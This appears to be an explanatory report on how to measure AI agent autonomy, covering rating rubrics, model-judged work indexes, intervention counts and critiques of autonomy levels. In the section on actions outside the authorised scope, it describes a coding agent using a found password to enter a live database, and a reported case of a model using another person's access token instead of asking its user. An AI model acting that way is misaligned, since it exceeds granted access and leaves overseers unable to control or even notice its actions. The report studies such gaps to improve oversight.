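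Agreement between the raters also doesn't show that the scores are right. The paper describes two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that carry out the work without one. Under the paper's rule, this mixture belongs at the middle level, but the consensus scores put GraphRAG at the lowest level of autonomy and Dream Team at the highest. There may be a good reason, such as the person being the main source of input in one application and a fallback in the other, but the rubric doesn't include that distinction.

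A rater can misjudge an agent's level even when its setting is clear. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is closer to level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects in time, than to level 5, where it needs approval. A rater who checks only the "always" setting would give the agent the same score with or without the automatic reply.

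Cihon and colleagues list other things that the code doesn't show at all: behaviour that emerges only in complex environments, the agent's adjustments to what users tell it, and the effects of its actions on its surroundings. The code also doesn't show whether users are competent to oversee the agent. Some applications, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build agents with different degrees of autonomy, so they have no single level. Anyone who inspected only the vendor's code would give Firms A and B the same score.

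Code inspection is more useful than this suggests, because the developers of the ten applications mostly kept AutoGen's default settings. An evaluator who knows a framework's defaults can make a reasonable guess about many products built on it. Composio's developers, however, consistently overrode the default and let agents run code outside the protective container.

### Asking the people who do the work

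People who work with an agent every day know things that its code doesn't show, such as how often they have to intervene. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) reports assessments of this kind from nine core contributors. The team, from the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute, trained a small open language model and used agents throughout, from data processing to deployment. The contributors rated the agents' autonomy higher in running experiments, monitoring and deployment, and considered the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms more dependent on human judgement.

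The pattern is plausible and partly matches OpenAI's figures, in which agents complete a far larger share of monitoring tasks alone than of most other work. But the nine contributors had a reason to rate the agents generously, because they had helped to build the way of working they were rating, and their paper presents it as one of the model's four key technical highlights. They may also have had a reason to rate the agents low on architecture, since few researchers would want to conclude that a machine can do the most prestigious part of their job. Neither possibility shows that the ratings are wrong, but an outside rater working from the same records would have made them more convincing.

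With so few raters, the spread of ratings matters as much as the average. Nine people who all choose level 3 have the same average as nine who choose 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The first group shares a view of the task, but people in the second may have different tasks in mind or read the rubric differently, and only one of them chose level 3.

Surveys of staff have other problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, and METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions divided the subject. It also cited its own earlier research, which found that people have difficulty giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

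Informal polls are weaker still. In Slack votes in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The same article reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, because an employee can work much faster on some tasks while the project as a whole waits for something else. The employees' answers are therefore a poor measure of overall progress.

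Evaluators can improve staff ratings by asking about particular pieces of recent work instead of asking "What level does the agent reach in data processing?", which employees may answer with a general impression. An evaluator could ask, "In the last job you gave the agent, what did you change before you accepted the result?" The employee can look up the answer, and somebody else can then assign the level.

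### Having a model rate work records

A company with thousands of tasks to rate can't easily have people read all the records, so it may use a language model instead. Anthropic did this in September for an index of how far its model Claude automates its AI research and development. The index uses Epoch AI's rubric, in which level 4 means that AI "leads" the task.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic assigned the levels. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It organised the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 were categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude model acting as judge assigned the levels.

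By August, Claude led 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% was at level 3 or above and that none of the measured work reached level 5, full autonomy. More than 64% must therefore have been at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, so the 26% figure depends heavily on where the judge separates level 3 from level 4. If the judge had moved a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4, the figure would have been over 32%.

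The weights matter just as much, but none of these news reports explains how Anthropic weighted the categories. An invented example shows how much could depend on the weights.

| Category | Tasks in the sample | Hours of work | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| Writing training code | 30 | 300 | 3 |
| Designing experiments | 10 | 600 | 3 |

AI leads one of the three categories, so its share is 33% if every category counts equally, 60% if every task does, and 10% if every hour does. People spend less time on work once AI leads it, so if the weights are the hours people actually spent, a category loses weight just as AI takes it over, and the index understates the change. Using the hours the work would have taken without AI avoids this, but someone has to estimate them.

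The rise since February is the more striking claim, and it depends on how Anthropic rated February. IT之家 describes only the July sample. If Anthropic used the same judge and rubric for records from both periods, much of any constant bias would cancel out. The low February figure would then be somewhat reassuring, because a judge that routinely misrated close collaboration as leading would probably have done so in February too. If an earlier model or a different method produced the February ratings, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Even the same judge might make more mistakes in August, when more of the work was probably close to the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

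A model judge can apply one rubric to every task, which no group of busy researchers would do, and another company could repeat the exercise. But a Claude model was judging evidence that Claude had gathered about Claude's own work, so the two models may share the same errors. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The company calls the index a prototype and plans to let outside evaluators verify its measurements.

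A fairly small human check would help. Suppose people re-rate 100 of the tasks that the judge put at level 4 and 100 of those it put lower. They confirm 70 of the first group and move three of the second up to level 4. If every task counts equally, the corrected share is 0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.03, or about 20%. The evaluators should draw both groups at random and hide the judge's ratings from the people re-rating the tasks. If they check only the tasks at level 4, they will miss those that the judge rated too low.

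### Rating usage transcripts

Transcripts contain each instruction and correction, whereas work records describe tasks after the fact, often in the words of the people who did them. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, includes a measure of how much autonomy users give the model (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the sample was one million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and one million transcripts from its API, through which other software uses Claude. All date from November 2025.

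Here too, Anthropic used Claude as the rater, having it answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. The answers produced five kinds of measure, including autonomy, task complexity and success. Anthropic compared the results with external benchmarks and describes the measures as directionally accurate. That supports using them for broad comparisons, such as between countries or kinds of work, more than relying on any single rating.

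The Economic Index also sorts conversations into automation and augmentation, a distinction easily confused with autonomy. In augmentation, the user learns something, gets feedback or works on a task with Claude over several rounds. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. A request for a one-line translation is directive, although Claude has hardly anything to decide. Claude may make hundreds of choices while a user spends an afternoon refining a program with it, but that conversation counts as augmentation.

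The directive share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Claude probably didn't become less capable that autumn. Anthropic suggests new product features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with it more collaboratively. It also concludes that the August figure overstated how quickly use was shifting towards automation. An evaluator who compared only January with August would have found a steep trend, so it helps to have several samples before describing one.

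Transcripts are the best of these four kinds of evidence for exercised autonomy, but they don't record what happens after the conversation ends. If a user copies a program out of Claude.ai and spends two hours fixing it, the transcript looks the same as if the program had worked immediately.

### When the evidence points to different levels

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures of how far AI automates research, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A company could calculate this share from its accounts without asking anyone to choose a level. It would be a useful check on an index based on ratings, although spending on computing can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

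Two sources can seem to conflict only because they describe different things. According to Diario Popular, METR's review of Anthropic from August to October found that researchers there used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. This is compatible with an index on which Claude leads 26% of the work, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work and assist with most of the rest. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. This also fits the index if the tasks that Claude leads are mostly the less important ones. However, METR's review doesn't confirm the 26%, since METR set out to estimate the speed of progress.

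Firm B's evaluator may face a similar conflict. Suppose the settings and instructions allow the agent to work at level 4, but it asked the programmer for direction in most of the 100 jobs, which puts it at level 3. She should report both levels, citing the settings as evidence of granted autonomy and the records as evidence of exercised autonomy.

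## What a single level leaves out

### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator rates two agents on the same ten tasks, using Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels. The first agent is at level 3 on all ten, and the second is at level 1 on five and level 5 on the other five. Both have a mean level of 3, although the second agent is not at level 3 on any task.

The two agents would need quite different supervision. The first leads every task but consults its user on each, so the user has to be available throughout. With the second, the user directs half the tasks and the agent does the other half alone. A firm worried about unattended work would have five of the second agent's tasks to examine and none of the first's.

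Reporting the share of tasks at or above a threshold is better, but the choice of threshold can decide which agent looks more autonomous. The first agent has 100% of its tasks at level 3 or above, and the second has 50%. If the threshold is level 4, the first has none and the second still has 50%. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the number of tasks at each level, which takes only five numbers.

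A mean is easy to follow over time, and a rising mean shows that at least some tasks have moved up. But the first agent could turn into the second without any change in the mean, so a mean is safe to publish only next to the full distribution.

### Several quantities in one number

A thermostat switches the heating on and off all winter without human intervention, but it decides almost nothing. It belongs near the top of a scale that measures how little human involvement a machine needs, and at the bottom of one that measures how much the machine decides. An evaluator who averaged scores of 5 and 1 would place it at 3, the same level as an agent that plans a research project and consults its user.

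Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues give the thermostat example in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They observe that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. These correspond roughly to capability and granted autonomy.

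The same autonomy level can describe a weak machine that is well supervised and a strong one that is under-used. Designers can trust a machine too little or too much. NASA didn't fully trust the early Mars rovers to act alone because a failure would have been so costly, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to let a machine act freely in a situation it can't handle.

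AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the opposite of the thermostat. It was a major scientific advance, and its database covers more than 200 million proteins. But people generally give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success, so King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy.

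The best reply is that a scale need not merge these qualities. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels rank only the user's role, so a high level for a simple program is correct but not very informative. This reply holds as long as readers know what the scale leaves out, but not when a vendor presents the level as a grade for the whole product.

### Permission, ability and behaviour

Even a scale with one clear subject can confuse readers who don't know whether a level describes what a system is allowed to do, what it can do or what it did. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose separate ratings for permission and capability. The researchers work at the oil company ExxonMobil and developed the scheme for its internal approval of AI agents.

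Their capability levels run from C1, a model or tool that gives results when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Their permission levels run from A1 to A5:

- At A1, people do the work and call on the agent for single tasks.
- At A2, the agent only advises.
- At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or covered by some way of limiting the damage.
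- At A4, people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps.
- At A5, people set policies and delegate the decisions.

The evaluator first assesses capability, which sets an upper limit on permission. The organisation then asks whether the risk at that limit is acceptable and, if not, considers lower levels. If the risk is still too high at A1, the system needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil applied this to an agent that repairs gaps in drilling data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the agent locates the gaps, checks the logs for the cause and starts a job to fill them. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that depends on the result. They rate a second system, which advises oil-field engineers, C3 but allow it only A2, because its answers are hard to verify and installing equipment of the wrong size in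 a well is hard to undo.

A one-number scale would drop half of each result. If the company published only C4, readers might assume the data agent works unsupervised. They might assume the agent can do no more if they saw only A3. Publishing both numbers also lets the company change the permission without reassessing the agent, for example to A2, which Zheng and colleagues consider a workable setting for the same system.

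However, they do not fully separate capability from permission. Their table allows a C1 system A1 permission at most, which means a person has to call on the system each time. A thermostat would be C1 at best, so by this rule it could not run unattended. Elsewhere they accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is more sensible but contradicts the table.

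Reversibility is another weak point. The paper justifies A3 for the data agent partly on the grounds that its repairs are reversible, but it also warns that a repair job can introduce errors silently. People can reverse an error only after noticing it, so the permission level depends on how good the monitoring is.

### Actions outside the authorised scope

Neither rating describes how an agent behaves. Suppose Firm B allows its coding agent to edit one project without approval. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter the company's live database and changes a table. Nobody gave it permission to do this, so its granted autonomy hasn't changed, and an evaluator who inspects the settings the next day will assign the same level as before.

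Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a case from internal use in which the model needed access to a code-hosting service. It found another person's access token and used it instead of asking its user to log in. An evaluator would not have known from the user's permissions that this could happen.

Levels were never meant to record incidents, and SAE's standard says so openly. Somebody therefore has to keep a separate incident record, just as the police keep a record of offences separate from a driver's licence, which states what its holder may drive. For an agent, that record would include the number of actions outside its scope, the number of actions examined and the harm that resulted. Three out-of-scope actions in 60,000 is a rate of 0.5 per 10,000, but if one of them deleted a database, that may matter more than the rate.

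Counting human interventions won't fill this gap. If nobody noticed the agent entering the database, nobody intervened, and the agent's record looks perfect.

Evaluators should also ask how a firm enforces the limits. An instruction not to touch the database works only if the agent follows it, whereas an agent without a valid password can't get in. ExxonMobil's data agent passes each tool the identity of the person who made the request, limits how many times a process can repeat and keeps an audit record that nobody can alter. These controls make the agent more likely to stay within A3.

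### The case against levels

Some critics want to abandon levels altogether. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) calls them "counter-productive". The task force that wrote the report, which advised the US Department of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers.

The task force objected mainly that levels direct attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission. But a drone might follow its planned route by itself while one person operates the camera and another decides what to do about a new target. The drone is then at several levels at once, and the division of work may change before it lands.

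The task force also thought that levels had led to bad purchases. Program managers treated each level as the next thing to build, so developers added functions to the machine without asking what the whole team needed, and people had to fill the gaps. As demand for surveillance grew beyond what the system was designed for, it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, none of whom are reflected in a level assigned to the aircraft.

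In place of levels, the task force recommended examining a design from three sides:

- who uses the automation, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander
- how the division of work changes between launch, the main mission and landing
- what the automation costs in other respects, such as a gain in efficiency that makes a plan harder to revise

The department's planners used the task force's definition and framework as the starting point for *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to the defence industry.

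Bradshaw and colleagues support the task force and add three objections. First, it isn't always clear which of two actions is higher on a scale, so the levels may not even be in order. Second, scales treat different kinds of work as equivalent. For example, carrying out a task and coordinating with a colleague are different skills, and a machine that does the first perfectly may be a poor partner if it can't tell anyone what it is doing or when it will finish. Third, autonomy depends on the task and the situation, so a level without its context means little.

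Part of this criticism concerns a use that Sheridan and Verplank didn't have in mind. The task force itself says that people misread Sheridan's levels, which were a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook, also notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended their 1978 paper to guide system design. The ten levels require an evaluator to rate one decision at a time, so a drone that operates at several levels gets several ratings. The criticism still applies to assigning a single level to the whole mission.

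According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on flight-path systems, several airlines had adopted policies with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations, and some airlines concluded that these didn't form a hierarchy. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. This is stronger evidence than a theoretical objection because the airlines had tried using levels, but it concerns instructions to pilots, not the measurement of a product.

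### Whether more automation predicts worse recovery

Despite their faults, levels would be worth keeping if they predicted how well people and machines perform together. Researchers debated this in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. Kaber was worried by inconsistent results from individual experiments, but he wanted to make models of levels more detailed rather than abandon levels.

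Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that researchers should consider abandoning levels. Much of their argument concerns a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects people's work.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues counted automation as greater if it did more at a given stage of the work or extended to later stages, from gathering information to acting on a decision. They made two separate rankings of the conditions in each experiment, one by degree of automation and one by result, treating results as tied if the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged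 the values across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (how well people know what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, performance was better while everything worked and worse after the automation failed. People also tended to lose track of the situation and to report less work, although the workload results were mixed. Because the method uses only ranks, these figures show the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size. A design that slowed recovery by one second could score the same as one that slowed it by a minute.

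Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions. Across them, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. If so, the step from analysing information to selecting actions matters far more than the others, and evenly numbered levels don't show this. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, because no recovery result is listed for the other four.

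Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other people, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and some of these weren't doing their usual work. In those four, the values for routine performance are −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, averaging about 0.05. Only one tested recovery, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators used a full simulator of a control room. Greater automation left their performance and workload unchanged and improved their situation awareness, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

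These results undermine the claim that the pattern applies to complex workplaces, but they don't disprove it. There are only five experiments, their results differ widely, and there is almost no evidence from experts about recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may support useful predictions for simple tasks.

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels as handy and as the best thing researchers can offer designers, who shouldn't lose them before there is a replacement. They answer that a poor model can't be very handy, and that keeping it discourages the search for a better one. Their case is stronger where safety depends on the model's predictions, because a designer who relies on a wrong model may be worse off than one who knows there is none and tests the design.

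In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model and argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Wickens helped create both the four-function model and the meta-analysis, so he knew the evidence well but wasn't a neutral judge of it. Another commentary, *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber but called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and observation of people at work. Such studies would do more to settle the dispute than refining the scales further.

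### Profiles instead of ranks

If one number leaves out too much, an evaluator can report several, and the simplest alternative uses two. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, proposed in 2020 that designers rate human control and computer automation separately, because more of one need not mean less of the other. A digital camera rates high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings. A thermostat that nobody can adjust would rate high on automation and low on control.

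Levels that run from human control to independent operation can't represent the camera, because more of one always means less of the other on such a scale. On Shneiderman's axes, Firm B could raise its agent's rating for human control by adding an undo button and a plan that programmers can edit, without requiring approval for every action again. But an evaluator using these axes may give credit for controls that nobody uses. An undo button adds little control if the programmer doesn't know what the agent changed.

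The US National Institute of Standards and Technology led the development of another scheme, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), in the 2000s. It rates a robot on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. Firm B's agent may be as independent when it renames files in a test copy without help as when it restructures a live payment system, but ALFUS would also show that the second job is more complex and its environment more difficult. ALFUS requires evaluators to state the mission and environment before they rate independence, because a robot that needs no help in a car park may need a lot in a forest.

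Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). A chatbot may have high generality and low efficacy, while a driverless car has the reverse.

As an example, this profile covers ExxonMobil's data-repair agent, with the company's engineering adviser for comparison. The first two rows are Zheng and colleagues' ratings. The other rows come from applying the ideas of ALFUS and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to Zheng and colleagues' description.

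| Dimension | Data-repair agent | Engineering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C4 | C3 |
| Permission | A3 | A2 |
| Efficacy | Can change data in a working system | Gives advice only |
| Goal complexity | Divides a request into detection, diagnosis and repair | Sends each question to one specialist program |
| Generality | Data gaps and related faults on one platform | Searches reports, reads drawings and calculates equipment sizes |
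| Environment | Results can be checked against reliable records | About 20,000 free-text reports a year, with answers that are hard to check |

The profile shows a capable agent with a narrow job, real power to do damage and fairly good conditions for catching mistakes. Someone deciding how to supervise the agent would find this much more useful than "level 3". The profile still needs a row for exercised autonomy, which would require records of how often supervisors stepped in and whether the agent ever exceeded its permissions.

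The ranking is lost, because neither system is higher overall. The data agent is higher in the first four rows, but the adviser covers a wider range of tasks in a more difficult environment. Onnasch and colleagues had the same problem when one system automated more than another at an early stage but less at a later one. They saw no way to rank such pairs without an interval or ratio scale, and none of the experiments they combined included one.

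Unrankable pairs quickly become more common as dimensions are added. If every system were rated from 1 to 5 at random and independently on each of two dimensions, one system would rate at least as high as the other on both in 68% of pairs. That figure falls to 42% with three dimensions and 26% with four. Real ratings tend to rise together, so more pairs would be rankable in practice, but a buyer comparing ten products could still find that none rates at least as high as all the others on every dimension.

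Weighting the dimensions would produce a single ranking again, but it would also mean averaging levels whose steps may not be equal. A firm that needs a decision can instead set a condition on each relevant dimension. It might require approval whenever an agent can change a working system and nobody can check the result promptly. Under this rule, the data agent would need approval only for repairs that its supervisors couldn't check promptly, and the adviser would need none because it changes nothing itself.

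## Defining and counting an intervention

An agent's settings show how much independence a firm allows it. To measure how much of that independence the agent uses, an evaluator has to count how often people intervened while it worked. That count can vary more than tenfold depending on what qualifies as an intervention.

Suppose a third firm, Firm C, lets its coding agent read and edit files freely but requires a person to approve riskier commands. Here are its hypothetical records for one month.

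| | |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 |
| Actions the agent took or proposed | 4,000 |
| Running time, without waiting for people | 100 hours |
| Approval prompts | 600 (12 refused) |
| Questions from the agent | 40 |
| Interruptions | 30 |
| Later repairs | 20 |

If every human event counts as an intervention, Firm C had 690, or 3.45 per task. If only refusals, interruptions and repairs count, it had 62, or 0.31 per task.

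### Classifying human events

An evaluator can classify each event by who or what started it, when it happened and what it changed.

| Event | Started by | When | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rule | Before the action | Nothing, except that the action can go ahead |
| Refusal | A rule, which made the agent ask | Before the action | The action doesn't happen |
| Answer | The system, by asking | Between actions | What the agent knows or aims for |
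| Interruption | A person | During the run | The course of the work |
| Takeover | A person or the system | During the run | Who does the work |
| Remote advice | Usually the system | During the run | What the system knows, while it keeps control |
| Restart | A person | During or after a failed run | The whole run, which begins again |
| Later repair | A person | After the run | The result |

The causes in the first column help explain a change in the count. If events started by a rule become more common, someone has probably changed a setting. For instance, when Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code, the default setting still required approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Firm C would have had many more prompts under that setting. The agent may ask more questions because of a new model or vaguer requests. People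 may interrupt more often because the work is worse or because they are watching more closely.

Timing affects what the person can still prevent. A refusal stops a harmful command before it runs, whereas a repair comes after the damage.

### How to treat each kind

Approvals and refusals need separate counts, because only a refusal changes the agent's plan. Approval rates also depend on what the user is reviewing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Hyrax, a website that relays the company's figures, reports that they reject 39% of plans. If Firm C's programmers also reviewed 50 plans and rejected 20, the combined refusal rate would be about 5%, which matches neither the rate for commands (2%) nor the rate for plans (40%).

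Sometimes software, rather than a person, decides whether an AI agent's action may go ahead, as in Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found an automatic denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. An evaluator who searched those transcripts for denials would wrongly count these as human interventions.

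Logs can prevent this mistake by recording the source of each permission decision. Anthropic's documentation lists separate source labels for the configuration and for several kinds of user decision. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also records whether a decision came from its configuration or from the user, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). If a user gives standing permission for a type of command, that counts as one human event, however many later commands it covers.

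Answering an agent's question takes a person's time, but it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped in 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. An agent might have been able to choose an approach without asking, but it still would have needed a person to give it access. Evaluators should count answers separately from corrections. Otherwise an agent that never asks will look better than one that does, at least until someone has to correct its wrong guesses.

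Interruptions don't always correct an error either. In a sample of 500,000, also classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step. All of these count as interventions, since a person stopped the agent, but the log should include the reason. If Firm C's interruptions followed the same pattern, about ten of the 30 would have supplied missing context or corrections.

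In a takeover, the person does some of the work, so exposure should stop until the agent resumes. If a programmer is in control for 20 hours of a 100-hour log, the exposure is 80 hours. With 30 interruptions, the rate is 0.375 per hour rather than 0.3.

People can also help without taking control, for example by telling a driverless delivery van which side of a fallen tree to pass. Remote advice like this needs its own count, because counts of switches to manual driving, such as California's disengagement count, would not include it.

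Restarts can hide failures if the log counts each new attempt as a new task. Suppose people abandoned ten of Firm C's 200 tasks halfway and started them again. The log would show 210 tasks and no restarts. The evaluator should link every attempt to the original task and count the restart as an intervention, unless software restarted the run without human involvement.

Later repairs are the easiest events to miss, because people often make them in another program after the agent's log has ended. Research on robots offers a precedent for counting them. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich regard re-engineering a robot between runs as a form of interaction with it, and one that can take far more time than the robot spends working alone. They were referring to improving the robot rather than correcting its output, but both take human effort. A firm also needs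 a cut-off for counting repairs, such as 14 days after each task ends. Without one, tasks from the end of the month will seem to need fewer repairs because people have had less time to find the faults.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. If a programmer sends three messages about the same fault before the agent resumes, it is more sensible to count one event than three. The same problem arises with "turns", the stretches of work between human inputs. Anthropic ends a turn when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, which would give Firm C 270 turns averaging 22 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a series of interactions "bounded by human input". If clicking on an approval prompt counts as human input, Firm C had 870 turns averaging seven minutes.

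### The formulas

Once the events are classified, an evaluator can calculate five measures. In the table, I and E still stand for interventions and exposure, and T is running time. N is the number of tasks, and N₀ is the number the agent finished without an intervention. G is the number of required gates, and D is the number of consequential decisions. For each kind of event, n is the number of events and t is the average time a person spends on one.

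| Measure | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | I / E | Following similar work over time |
| Mean time between interventions | T / I | Judging how long people can leave the agent |
| Share of tasks finished without an intervention | N₀ / N | Deciding which jobs to hand over completely |
| Required gates per consequential decision | G / D | Judging how much permission the process demands |
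| Share of human time | sum of (n × t) / T | Planning staff and costs |

Firm C's rate of 3.45 human events per task is an example of the first measure. So is its gate rate of 15% (600 prompts for 4,000 actions). The gate rate would fall to 7.5% if the agent divided the same work into 8,000 smaller actions with the same 600 prompts, so actions are a poor unit for comparing agents with different designs.

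The mean time between interruptions was 100 hours divided by 30 interruptions, or about 3.3 hours. This figure is easy to understand, but it depends on the agent's speed. If a faster model did the same 200 tasks in 50 hours with 30 interruptions, the mean would fall to 1.7 hours, even though people interrupted it no more often per task. The mean also doesn't show whether interruptions were clustered. If 20 of the 30 came in the first ten hours, while the programmers were still learning to write clear requests, the mean for the remaining 90 hours would be nine hours. If there are no interruptions, the mean is undefined, and the evaluator needs a confidence interval instead.

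The share of tasks finished without an intervention depends on how the interventions are distributed across tasks. Firm C had 50 interruptions and repairs, or 0.25 per task. If each affected a different task, 75% of tasks had none. If they all fell in 20 difficult tasks, 90% had none, and the firm could hand most of its work to the agent and keep a person on the difficult tasks, provided it could recognise them in advance. A task should count towards this share only if the agent finished it successfully, because a task that failed unnoticed would also have no interventions.

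The formula for gates comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work with molecules. They define a mandatory gate as a human intervention that the ordinary workflow can't continue without, such as a required check of a protocol before laboratory instruments run it. They exclude monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and the setting of initial constraints. Their measure would therefore count none of Firm C's interruptions and repairs, so it is useful for describing how much autonomy an agent was granted but not for judging how well the agent worked.

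The formula also requires someone to decide which decisions are consequential. If 500 of Firm C's 4,000 actions are consequential, it gives 600 / 500, or 1.2 gates per consequential decision. The result is above 1 because many of the gates are on trivial commands. Counting only the gates on consequential decisions would be clearer. If there were 240 of those, people had to approve 48% of consequential decisions.

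Li and colleagues also propose reporting the share of episodes that an agent completes with no mandatory gate. If the 600 prompts were spread over 160 of Firm C's tasks, this share could be at most 20%, even if every prompt led to an approval and every result was perfect.

The share of human time gives more weight to the events that take longer. Here is the calculation for Firm C, with invented times.

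| Event | Number | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 600 | 10 seconds | 100 minutes |
| Answers | 40 | 3 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Interruptions | 30 | 6 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Repairs | 20 | 30 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Total | 690 | | 1,000 minutes |

The agent ran for 6,000 minutes, and human time was 16.7% of that. Approval prompts made up 87% of the events but only 10% of the human time, while repairs made up 3% of the events and 60% of the human time. A manager who wanted to save staff time would do better to look into the 20 repairs than the 600 prompts, but would choose the prompts if guided only by a simple count of events.

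### Neglect time and fan-out

Researchers in human-robot interaction developed time-based measures because they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. One of their examples is a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. Its neglect time shortens when there are more rocks and trees in the way, although the robot is the same.

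A long neglect time isn't always an advantage. Slowing the robot down lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot might also work alone for hours, but only after someone has written its instructions in formal logic. Olsen and Goodrich therefore compared neglect time (NT) with interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person has to spend on the robot before leaving it again:

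attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

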